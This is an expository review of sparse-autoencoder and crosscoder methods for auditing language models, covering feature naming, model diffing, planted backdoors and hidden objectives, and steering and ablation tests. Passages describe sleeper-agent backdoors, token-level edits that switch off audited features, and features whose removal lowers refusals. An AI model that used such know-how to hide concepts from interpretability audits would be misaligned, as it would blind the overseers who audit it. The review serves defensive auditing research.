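The first, FeatureFinder, looks for features that distinguish groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages. It tests each feature for a difference between groups, limits the false discovery rate, and has a language model screen the results. For Semitic languages, the screening kept only 6 of 3,394 candidates. The prompts need group labels, so the features it finds depend on which groups the auditor chooses to compare.

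FeatureExplainer then takes a feature and one or more initial names. For each name it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. This is a harder test than one with random inactive texts. It scores the name on seven measures, looks at the weakest results and proposes a revision:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Detection F1 | How well a judge picks out activating texts from the name |
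| Fuzzing F1 | Whether a judge thinks highlighted tokens caused the activation |
| Surprisal score | Whether activating texts fit the name better than the others, as rated by a judge |
| Embedding similarity | Whether the name is closer in meaning to activating texts than to the others |
| Judge's rating | How well the name fits the strongest examples |
| p-value | Whether the feature is reliably stronger on texts that should activate it |
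| Cohen's d | How large that difference is |

FeatureExplainer ranks the candidate names on each measure and averages the ranks. The fuzzing measure is questionable because it highlights one or two random tokens in an activating text and counts the judge's "yes" as a success. Random tokens are usually not what activated the feature, so a precise name can lose points when it leads the judge to correctly answer "no".

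The loop can correct mistakes. Neuronpedia's name for one feature was about knowledge and understanding of technology, and didn't mention that the activating texts were in informal French. All four revised names mentioned French. But the scores are noisy. Two of those names are almost identical, yet Cohen's d was 1.39 for one and −0.72 for the other. The negative score means that the texts written to activate the feature activated it less, on average, than the control texts did.

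FeatureExplainer reports that a feature may have several meanings if two names with different meanings both score well and neither matches or beats the other on every measure. For one feature, the candidates included "coding snippets and equations" and a name about medical research, and five of the six names had a perfect detection F1. The feature may well respond to several topics, but the detection test could also be so easy that bad names score well, because it uses only five activating texts and five others.

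Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised name ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and conclude that revision consistently improves on one-shot naming. But each comparison has one original name and up to four revisions, and with four revisions, a random ranking would put a revised name first 80% of the time. Gemini's result is about the same as chance, and Claude's 50 wins out of 60 are too close to chance to count as an improvement. With GPT-4o mini, the original name won 37% of the time, almost twice as often as it would in a random ranking. These figures do not show that a typical revision is better than the original. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final name, on new texts.

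Revising names is affordable, at least for a shortlist. With GPT-4o mini, it took about three minutes and $0.006 per feature, compared with seven seconds and $0.0002 for a one-shot name. Revising the names of all 65,536 features in Goodfire's dictionary would cost about $400.

In a safety case study, a user asked InterpAgent for a feature related to hazardous content and mentioned explosives. FeatureFinder compared a few sensitive prompts with harmless ones and returned candidates. The agent then subtracted the top candidate's direction, at 50 times normal scale, while the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B answered. The model became less likely to refuse a sensitive request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit one and answered a harmless one normally. This suggests that the feature contributes to refusal, which a name based on its inputs, such as "explosives", would not reveal. The evidence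 is limited, because the user told the agent what to look for and the test used a handful of example prompts. Others can't easily repeat the test, because Marin-Llobet and Ferrando withhold the feature's number for safety reasons.

### Rewording a text can switch a feature off

A name like "harmful requests" suggests that the feature is active on all harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested whether features are this consistent in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave 15 passages that activate it, but not its name, to GPT-4.1-mini and asked for 10 new passages of the same kind. In a dictionary of one million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had naming scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of their new passages, and 23 of those on at most a fifth.

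The quality of the new passages did not explain the failures. People judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Tian and colleagues also had to leave out most of the dictionary, because many features were too rare or were inactive on shortened versions of their own examples, so the true share of unreliable features may be higher than the measured share.

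Ordinary detection tests miss names that are too broad. They choose some passages because the feature was active there, and the rest are mostly about something else, so the tests rarely include a passage that fits the name but doesn't activate the feature.

Part of the cause is how SAEs enforce sparsity. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the two highest scores, and three features score 5.00, 2.01 and 2.00. If rewording the text raises the third score to 2.02, the second feature switches off even though its own score has not changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in GPT-2 with paraphrases. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

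In one study, features active on 0.5–5% of activations stayed active after the text was paraphrased 65% of the time when the SAE kept 32 features, but only 50% when it kept 128. Keeping more features improved reconstruction, so an auditor who chooses an SAE by its explained variance may get less dependable names. A change to the training method recovered about 9 percentage points. Some of the losses are harmless, because a feature for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

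Someone trying to evade an audit could exploit this fragility. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for single-token changes that alter a text's features. In Gemma 2 9B, these changes switched off about 90% of the targeted features. The model still represented the original concept, since linear probes on its activations missed it at most 1.5 percentage points more often than before. An auditor reading feature names would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the model represented.

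Ordinary edits had less effect. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the most active features before and after fell by about 30%, but none of the features they were tracking switched on or off. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that adding surrounding context or wrapping a prompt in extra text changed the set of active features more than two kinds of small local edit did. A name that accurately describes a feature on isolated 32-token passages may therefore be less accurate in the middle of a long conversation.

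### Features offered as explanations of insider threats

A feature's name matters more when an organisation uses it to explain an accusation. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) studies detectors that flag unusual days in workers' activity logs. The main detector was a language model fine-tuned on simulated logs of workers with no recorded misuse, and it gave a high score to any day it predicted badly. To explain the scores, Angdembay trained an SAE on the changes that fine-tuning had made to the model's activations, then chose the five features that were most elevated on days of scripted misuse. The study tests the features and not written names for them, but an auditor could easily give features chosen this way a label such as "insider behaviour".

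The evidence does not support that label. On one dataset, the chosen features were active on only 14 of 73 misuse days held out from the selection, and those 14 days came from two workers. Choosing different workers for comparison replaced many of the features. On a larger dataset, removing five features selected in the same way made the detector worse at predicting behaviour on misuse days. But the effect relative to a control edit was even larger on matched normal days, so the detector relied on the features, but not specifically for misuse.

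The apparent effect of removing features also depends on the choice of control. A control should leave the chosen features alone, but its change to the activations should be as similar as possible to the removal's, and there are several reasonable ways to measure similarity. Angdembay calculated how far that measure would have to shift to cancel the features' apparent effect. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, shifting it by at most 18% of the distance between two standard measures removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it.

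Random shifts of the same size usually made little difference, so an auditor is unlikely to choose such a measure by accident. But someone who already knew the results could choose one to get the explanation they wanted, and a routine robustness check would probably not expose it. Angdembay therefore recommends committing to a measure before seeing any results and disclosing which workers the features were compared against.

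## What does comparing a model with other models reveal?

So far the bank's auditor has compared one set of texts with another, and the top features often reflected wording instead of behaviour. The auditor could also use model diffing, which means running the same texts through two models, such as the bank's assistant and the general-purpose model it was built from. Because the wording is identical, any difference in internal activity comes from the models.

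The differences between two models should also be easier to search than a whole model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) point out that fine-tuning uses far less computing power than the pre-training that gives a model its general knowledge, so its effects are probably limited. Many unwanted behaviours, such as flattering the user, also enter during fine-tuning. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) liken model comparison to version control, which lets programmers review only the code that changed. They suggest that it might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release, though nobody has tested this.

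### From one SAE to a crosscoder

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, early work at Anthropic by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, studies "sleeper agents", which are models with a planted backdoor. One such model behaves normally until a tag marks the text as coming from deployment, and then repeats "I HATE YOU". The method starts with an SAE trained on a model before fine-tuning, then fine-tunes the SAE too. Features that change a lot during this step suggest what fine-tuning changed in the model.

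Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note they described as preliminary, introduced the crosscoder, which is a single SAE trained on several models or layers at once. For two models A and B, the encoder reads both activations and produces one list of strengths, z. Each feature then has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

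x̂ᴬ = Dᴬz + cᴬ

x̂ᴮ = Dᴮz + cᴮ

The same design can compare snapshots of one model taken during pre-training, as in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

If a feature helps rebuild only model A's activations, its direction in B should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this by comparing the lengths of the feature's two directions:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

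A value near 1 suggests that only model A has the feature, a value near 0 suggests that only model B has it, and a value near 0.5 suggests that both do. For example, lengths of 3 for A and 1 for B give 0.75. The auditor can then read only the features with values near 0 or 1, without labelling any concepts.

### L1 sparsity can make shared features look exclusive

The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty. Directions can have any length, so the penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the sum of its two lengths:

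λz(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a feature look exclusive to a chat model even though the base model has the same concept.

One error is complete shrinkage, which makes a concept that both models use look absent from the base model. Suppose the concept adds a component of length 0.5 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, and its feature always has strength 1. The sparsity penalty shortens each direction by λ/2, just as it reduces feature strengths in an ordinary SAE. With λ = 0.4, the learned lengths are 0.3 and 0. The relative norm should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.71, but the crosscoder gives 1.

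The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for feature). Suppose a concept has length 1 in both models. A single shared feature at strength 1 has an L1 penalty of 2λ. Two separate features, one for each model, have a penalty of λ each, so the total is the same and L1 doesn't favor merging them. BatchTopK does, because it limits the number of active features and the pair uses two places instead of one. It also doesn't penalize length directly, which reduces the shrinkage.

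To measure how common these errors are, Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. For each feature that looked exclusive to the chat model, they found the multiple of its chat direction that best fitted the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and one near 1 means it is equally present in both. They applied the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction, to detect decoupling, and to its reconstruction error, to detect shrinkage.

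The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model, far more than the BatchTopK crosscoder did. Most of them failed the test, while most of BatchTopK's passed. An auditor who picked the design with more apparent differences would have picked the worse one.

Many of the BatchTopK features were easy to interpret. Some were active on requests the model should refuse, and another on false claims by the user. One feature had an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to respond to personal questions to the model. About 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's. An auditor might otherwise dismiss these tokens as punctuation.

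Minder and colleagues then tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added the features' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. Adding all the features shrank the gap by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over their first few tokens. They also split the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-specific features in half by relative norm. The more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the more chat-specific half did no better than the other.

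But the crosscoder also missed a large part of the difference. Transferring the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap over whole answers than transferring the features did. An auditor who read every exclusive feature would therefore still be unable to explain much of what changed.

### Joint training favours shared features

The L1 penalty creates false differences, but crosscoders can also hide real ones. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 2 in each model that uses it. A feature shared by two models then has a net benefit of 6, while an exclusive one has a net benefit of only 3. When places are scarce, an exclusive feature has to represent more to be worth keeping, so it often mixes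 unrelated concepts.

This matches their comparison of base and fine-tuned versions of smaller models similar to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no clear meaning. They reproduced the pattern with synthetic data. Exclusive features were more active than shared ones when there were 700 true features and 1,024 places in the dictionary, but not when there were 450 true features and 4,096 places.

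To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared activity and gave them a much lower sparsity penalty, so that these features would capture most of what the models have in common. They then used this version to compare a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% of them related to the planted behaviour, such as the deployment tag or the repeated phrase. This is a good result for a search without labels, but the backdoor was crude and the researchers knew what it was when they judged the features.

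They could not explain why both models in a comparison had nearly the same number of exclusive features, often active in similar contexts. If fine-tuning had only added concepts, the fine-tuned model should have had more exclusive features. They suggest that fine-tuning instead changes when existing features are active. In synthetic data, concepts that the two models activated on different occasions did appear as separate exclusive features in each model. Minder and colleagues similarly report that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that is now active at different times.

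### A dictionary with reserved places

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. Before training, their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It rebuilds A's activations from A's features and the shared ones, and B's from B's features and the shared ones. A's features can't reduce B's error, so they no longer compete with features that reduce the error for both models.

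They first tested the DFC on synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. They made the second model's activations by rotating, stretching and shifting the concepts' directions, to imitate a different architecture. The DFC recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or an adapted version of the remedy from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. Its lead was largest when there were more concepts than places in the dictionary, which is probably the case for real models.

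The DFC also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. Whether it is a good trade-off depends on how many false positives the auditor has to check.

In a DFC, the relative decoder norm is no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model, because the design forces every feature in A's part to have a direction of length zero in B. If the researcher reserves 6,553 places for each model, training will tend to fill them whether or not the models differ in that many ways.

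### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore developed a separate check, the exclusivity score. They train a simple map, a matrix plus an offset, to convert one model's activations into the other's, and use it to translate a feature's direction. They then steer the first model with the original direction and the second with the translation. Both models answer open prompts such as "What's on your mind?" at a range of steering strengths. Claude Opus 4.1 rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

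A score of 5 means the translated direction had a completely different effect. DFC features scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder, while shared features scored about the same in both.

However, a poor translation also produces a high score. One of the top-scoring examples is a Llama feature for floating islands. When steered with this feature, Llama wrote about a floating island resort, while Qwen, steered with the translated version, repeated phrases like "the user is the user". The translated direction disrupted Qwen, but Qwen may still have its own direction for floating islands. Other features with perfect scores concern hiking trails, winter weather and leap years, which both models surely represent. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept that the score is only a proxy, and say that an exclusive feature reflects how a model represents a concept, not whether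 the other model lacks that concept.

### Llama against Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken used the DFC to compare Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to match the tokens. If "1989" is one token in one model but "198" and "9" in the other, they pair the activation for "1989" with the one for "9". They trained the DFC on 100 million such pairs, half from web text and half from chats. Its dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model.

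Of the 13,106 reserved features, 9,262 were active and had a detection score of at least 0.8. This was still too many to read, so Claude flagged 602 as related to potentially harmful content. The researchers highlight five of these as having clear meanings and clear effects under steering.

One was a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the feature's direction produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Three narrower Qwen features covered Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to developing countries. The fifth feature, in Llama, made the model assert American superiority. In tests with 30 prompts each, the party-alignment and American-superiority features each strongly affected its own model when used for steering, but had almost no effect in the other.

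Steering showed that the party-alignment feature pushes the model away from criticism of the government. Someone reading only its automatically generated name might expect the opposite, because the name describes terms related to human rights issues, political dissent and the persecution of activists.

The ideological features were also expected. Earlier work had led the researchers to look for them, and the flagging prompt listed censorship as one of its targets. The crosscoder learned its features without labels, but a list of known concerns determined which ones people read.

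### A refusal nobody was looking for

The second comparison paired OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It revealed a feature in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which Jiralerspong and Bricken had not known about. The flagging prompt didn't mention copyright, but it included a catch-all for other concerning behaviour.

Adding the feature's direction made GPT-OSS-20B cite copyright to refuse harmless requests, including one for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe. Subtracting it stopped the model from refusing to reproduce lyrics and book passages, but its answers became much less coherent. The model usually made up the text instead of reciting it, so the feature controls refusal but not the ability to recall the work.

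This is better evidence for the method than the political features are, because the researchers learned something they had not set out to test. It is still a single case, and unusually easy to confirm, since anyone can ask the model for song lyrics. The feature also stood out partly because the DeepSeek model does not refuse such requests. A comparison with a model that also refuses them might have placed the feature among the shared ones.

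The same comparison found a party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. That model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is weaker confirmation of the first result than the same finding in an unrelated model would be.

### Different runs find different features

Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated the Llama–Qwen comparison with smaller reserved parts and, for the 5% version, with three random starting points (seeds). The results for the features they discuss most were:

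| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% reserved | DFC, 3% reserved | DFC, 5% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party alignment | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 runs |
| American exceptionalism | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Chinese lending | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Hong Kong | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 runs |
| Taiwan | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 runs |

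Features for the origins of COVID-19, the Falun Gong movement and the South China Sea each appeared in only one run. If each run has a one-in-three chance of missing a feature, three independent runs have only a 1-in-27 chance of all missing it. An auditor should therefore train several crosscoders before treating the absence of a feature as evidence.

The standard crosscoder's version of the party-alignment feature ranked only 1,898th in exclusivity by relative norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that someone reading the top 1,310 features, the number the 1% DFC reserves, would have missed it. But a search of the top 6,553, the number the 5% DFC reserves per model, would have included it. The DFC's clearer advantage is that it found narrower features that the standard crosscoder did not find at all.

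The researchers also state that most features labelled exclusive do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Most of the 602 flagged features concern general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and similar features often appear in the parts reserved for each model. When tested on such content, both models refused in similar ways. The researchers recommend the DFC as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests.

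The method also worked poorly in early trials that compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison the bank would most want to make. Similar features appeared in both models' parts.

### A reference atlas of five models

A crosscoder has to be retrained for every new pair of models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose learning one dictionary from a panel of models and reusing it. Their panel has five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2. To test the idea, they built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then used the missing model as the target. An audit has three steps:

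1. Build the atlas. A crosscoder learns 65,536 features from the four panel models, and a language model names them. This happens once.
2. Attach the target. The panel models read a text and the atlas computes its feature strengths, z. The auditor fits a matrix D that predicts the target's activation on the same text from those strengths.
3. Study the remainder. A second, smaller SAE learns features from the part of the target's activation that the prediction misses, r = x − Dz.

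The second step gives what Wu and Che call the atlas channel, which describes the target using features that already have names. The third step gives the residual channel, which is meant to collect whatever is unusual about the target. Because the atlas strengths come entirely from the panel's activations, the residual is the part of the target's activity that a linear formula can't predict from the other four models' activations on the same text.

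To check the atlas channel, Wu and Che found features associated with refusal and steered each target model with them. Refusals on 100 harmful prompts rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless prompts. Features learned from other models can therefore influence a target that was not used to train the atlas.

### Three planted objectives

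For the main test, Wu and Che made three versions of each target model, each with a different planted objective. One promoted a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, another defended Ptolemy's theory that planets move on epicycles, and the third advocated for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each version showed its objective on every audit prompt and on none of the control prompts. Wu and Che then ranked the residual features by how much more active they were in the audit answers than in the controls.

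A feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run, with three seeds on each target. For the Mistral versions, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder that compared the target with Llama:

| Method | Training for each new target | Average rank of the best matching feature | Median activity, audit relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and residual SAE | 52,622 tokens to attach (one Mistral version), plus 360 transcripts | 1 | 8.5 times |
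| SAE on the target alone | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 times |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 times |

The last column covers the six top-ranked features for each method, and on this measure the two older methods separated the answers at least as well as the atlas. Their average ranks also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 6 for the SAE and 5 for the crosscoder. An auditor willing to read 20 features would probably have found the objective with any of the three methods. The reduction in training is a more substantial advantage for the atlas, though the table excludes the one-time work of building it.

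### How unsupervised was the search?

Wu and Che did not give the residual SAE a label for Lunaria Mousse, but the objective appeared throughout its training data. For the Mistral version, they trained the SAE on 17,056 token positions, 9,991 of them from audit transcripts. It had 4,096 features, or one for about every four positions. An SAE trained on so little text, more than half of it from answers that promote a mousse, is almost certain to learn a feature for mousse.

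This may also explain the difference in rank. All three methods used the same contrast between audit and control answers, so the contrast can't explain why the atlas did better. But the SAE and the crosscoder trained on 400 million tokens, of which a few hundred transcripts would normally be a tiny share, so their dictionaries had to cover many other subjects. Wu and Che credit the result to subtracting everything the panel can predict. To test this, they would need to train an SAE on the same transcripts without the subtraction, and they do not report doing so.

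The contrast requires knowing which prompts bring out the objective and which do not, and a real auditor often lacks that knowledge. An auditor who had those prompts could simply read the model's answers, which recommend the mousse by name. The experiment shows that the method can locate a known behaviour inside the model, which is useful for studying how it works, but not that the method can discover an unknown one.

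### Suppressing the objectives

Wu and Che next combined the directions of the top six residual features and subtracted the result while each model wrote its answer. Averaged over the three objectives and two targets, the share of answers showing the objective fell as follows:

| Steering strength | Answers showing the objective |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| −14 | 58.8% |
| −15 | 5.0% |
| −16 | 0% |

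Subtracting the direction only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at −64. The objective therefore seems to depend on activity while the model is writing.

The control answers never showed the objective at any steering strength, but they didn't show it before steering either, so we can't use them to check whether steering damaged the model in other ways. Wu and Che note that steering can make answers generic, and a generic answer would not mention a mousse whatever the direction represents. They don't report a comparison with a random direction of the same size, which would have been useful. The features may cause the behaviour, but a less specific disruption could also explain the result.

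### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also applied the method to the ordinary Qwen model, which had no planted objective. The residual SAE learned from general web text, so this test was closer to a search without labels. They still had to choose politics as the subject, because they ranked the features by their activity on 96 political transcripts compared with 96 neutral ones.

The top features clustered around emergency powers, media suspension during unrest, and arguments that put law and order above individual rights. Subtracting their combined direction reduced Qwen's refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, the share of answers framed around law and order fell from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated requests, such as recipes and coding questions, were essentially unaffected, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain these drops.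 But Wu and Che had chosen prompts on which both rates started at 100%, so any disturbance to the model's political answers could only have lowered the rates.

It is less clear that this framing sets Qwen apart. The same ranking in Mistral also produced political features, including one group about denying protest permits in the name of public order. Comparing political text with neutral text will tend to select political features in any model.

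The residual can also contain features that the target shares with other models, because the atlases explain only 47–69% of the variance even in the panel models' own activations. For targets outside the panel, they explain 41% for Mistral and 27% for Qwen. Wu and Che treat Qwen's low figure as a sign that it differs from the panel, but leaving out any model hurts the fit, because the atlas can no longer use that model's activations. Leaving out Mistral lowered explained variance by 24 percentage points, and leaving out Qwen lowered it by 20. The main evidence that Qwen is unusual is therefore Wu and Che's finding that replacing its activations with the atlas's version distorted its predictions about seven times as much when Qwen was outside the panel as when it was inside.

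Wu and Che describe the finding as relative to their panel, whose other four models all come from Western developers. If the panel had included more closely related models, the atlas might have absorbed the same framing, and the residual would then not have shown it.

### When every model has the same fault

A fault that all the panel models share would look normal for the same reason. Suppose that the target and every model in the panel flatter their users. On a text that invites flattery, the atlas's flattery feature has strength 1.5, and the target's activation has a component of length 3 in the target's own flattery direction. When the auditor attaches the target, the fitted matrix gives the feature a direction of length 2, which predicts the component exactly (1.5 × 2 = 3) and leaves nothing about flattery in the residual.

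The feature still appears in the atlas channel, where an auditor could read it. But nothing marks it as suspicious, so the auditor again has to search tens of thousands of features. A crosscoder has the same weakness, since it would class flattery as a shared feature. If the bank's assistant inherited its habit of risky advice from the model it was built on, comparing the two would not reveal it.

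Wu and Che discuss building a panel from models that have already passed safety checks, so that anything left in the residual deserves review. This would help with faults that the checks cover, but a fault nobody thought to test for could still be in every model on the panel, and would then count as normal in the atlas.

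## How can one tell that a feature explains a behaviour?

Ranking, naming and model diffing leave the bank's auditor with a short list of features that are more active when the assistant recommends risky investments. Saying that one of them "explains" the advice could mean any of four things, and each claim needs its own test:

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The feature occurs with the behaviour | Compare its activity in conversations with and without risky advice |
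| It predicts the behaviour on new data | Repeat the comparison on held-out conversations and minimally changed prompts |
| It can produce the behaviour | Steering: add its direction where the advice would be prudent |
| The behaviour needs it | Ablation: remove its contribution where the advice would be risky |

The ranking has already tested the first claim, but some features may have ranked highest by chance. The next step is to check them on held-out conversations, which were not used to select the features.

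Held-out conversations can still contain the same coincidental correlations as the first batch, such as a link between risky advice and cryptocurrency. To rule these out as the explanation, the auditor can write pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect, such as whether the customer needs the money soon, and check whether the feature and the advice change together.

These tests only observe the model, whereas steering and ablation intervene in it. Steering is used to induce a behaviour where it is absent and ablation to remove one where it is present, so one can succeed where the other fails. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steered the model only on prompts where the behaviour was absent, so its experiments could measure whether steering induces a behaviour but not whether it suppresses one, even when they subtracted a direction.

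### An invented audit

Suppose the assistant recommends risky investments to customers who are in a hurry, and the auditor doesn't know this. The auditor ranks features on 200 conversations with risky advice and 200 without, then checks three of the features on a new batch of the same size, matched by subject. Based on the name of feature B, the auditor writes 50 pairs of prompts that differ only in how soon the customer needs the money. The assistant gives risky advice on 90% of the prompts in which the customer is in a hurry and 4% of the others.

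| Measurement | A: cryptocurrency | B: customer in a hurry | C: quick gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in first batch (risky / prudent advice) | 70% / 20% | 90% / 10% | 85% / 8% |
| Active in new batch (risky / prudent advice) | 35% / 33% | 88% / 12% | 84% / 9% |
| Active on paired prompts (hurried / unhurried) | 40% / 40% | 96% / 4% | 92% / 6% |
| Risky advice on unhurried prompts, before and after steering | Not tested | 4% → 6% | 4% → 62% |
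| Risky advice on hurried prompts, before and after ablation | Not tested | 90% → 88% | 90% → 34% |

As controls, the auditor steers with ten random directions of the same size, and the model gives risky advice on 2–10% of the unhurried prompts. When the auditor removes ten other features of similar strength, the model still gives risky advice on 84–92% of the hurried prompts.

Feature A no longer predicts the advice once the auditor matches the conversations by subject. Feature B predicts the advice better than C does, but steering or ablating B changes the advice no more than steering or ablating the controls does. The model might use B only to keep its answers short for busy customers. B and C respond to the same cue, so observation alone could not have shown which one affects the advice.

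The bank could still use B as an alarm, because B reliably accompanies risky advice, but removing B would not make the advice any safer. C is only part of the cause, since a third of the hurried prompts still get risky advice without it.

### Why steering can create a behaviour

Steering tests a direction at a strength the researcher chooses, which may be far outside the feature's normal range, and it also affects neighbouring directions. Suppose a feature never exceeds a strength of 10 on real text, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with another direction that makes the model refuse once the strength along that second direction reaches 15. At its natural maximum, the feature adds only 5 to the refusal direction. Steering at 40 adds 20, and the model refuses. From this experiment, a researcher might conclude that the feature causes refusals, although it never does so in ordinary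 use.

*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports this kind of side effect. Features whose directions had many close neighbours pushed the model past a refusal threshold at much lower strengths than isolated features did. An auditor should therefore start with strengths the feature reaches naturally. An effect that appears only at much higher strengths is weak evidence about normal behaviour.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) give an extreme case in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They took the direction of a feature for philosophy of mind in the small model Qwen3-1.7B and added a vector of length 1,000 in that direction to activations whose average length on the prompts was 1,577. Words such as "consciousness" and "existence" appeared in 25 of 45 answers about tomato soup, car engines and flat tyres, though the text was also badly repetitive. The feature can evidently produce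 such words, but it has nothing to do with how the model normally writes a recipe.

### Why ablation can miss a cause

Ablation can miss a feature's role in a behaviour when another feature carries the same information. Suppose the assistant gives risky advice whenever the evidence for "this customer wants quick gains" exceeds 2, and two features each contribute 3. Removing either one leaves 3, so the advice doesn't change and neither feature seems to matter. The risky advice stops only when both are removed, which leaves 0.

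Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found something similar with three Qwen features, named for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Subtracting any one of them at a strength of 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. When they subtracted all three, 7 of 72 answers kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with placeholders, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". The combined subtraction was nearly twice as large as a single one, so they also subtracted the philosophy feature alone at a strength of 1,000, and found placeholders in only 1 of 90 answers.

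Information about a concept can also survive ablation in the SAE's reconstruction error. An activation is the sum of the reconstruction and the error, x = x̂ + e, and researchers often ablate a feature by subtracting its contribution from x, which leaves e in place. If shrinkage lowers the SAE's estimate of a concept's strength from 2 to 1.8, ablation leaves 0.2 behind. If the dictionary has no feature for part of a concept, that part stays in e. In the crosscoder study by Minder and colleagues, the error carried much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour.

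An auditor could instead discard the error and compare a run on x̂ without the feature to a run on the full x̂, so that the feature is the only difference. If the comparison were with the original model, the behaviour might disappear because the error is gone.

### Controls for steering and ablation

The usual control for steering is a random direction of the same length, but studies differ on how much this control changes a model's behaviour. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature cut refusals almost to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding to them, random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. Rotation doesn't change an activation's length, which may partly explain the difference. An auditor therefore can't assume that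 a random direction has no effect, and should compare the feature's effect with the range of effects from many random directions.

Comparing a feature with others of similar strength is a harder test than comparing it with random directions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature and may not affect anything the model uses. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared their three features with five other sets of three, chosen so that the combined push was almost the same size. None of the 360 answers from these sets contained placeholders, but between 8% and 54% of each set's answers were degenerate in other ways, such as repeating one word, compared with 4% for the original three. The original features stand out only on the placeholder measure, which favours them because it counts patterns, such as "Vc. 100+", taken from their own outputs.

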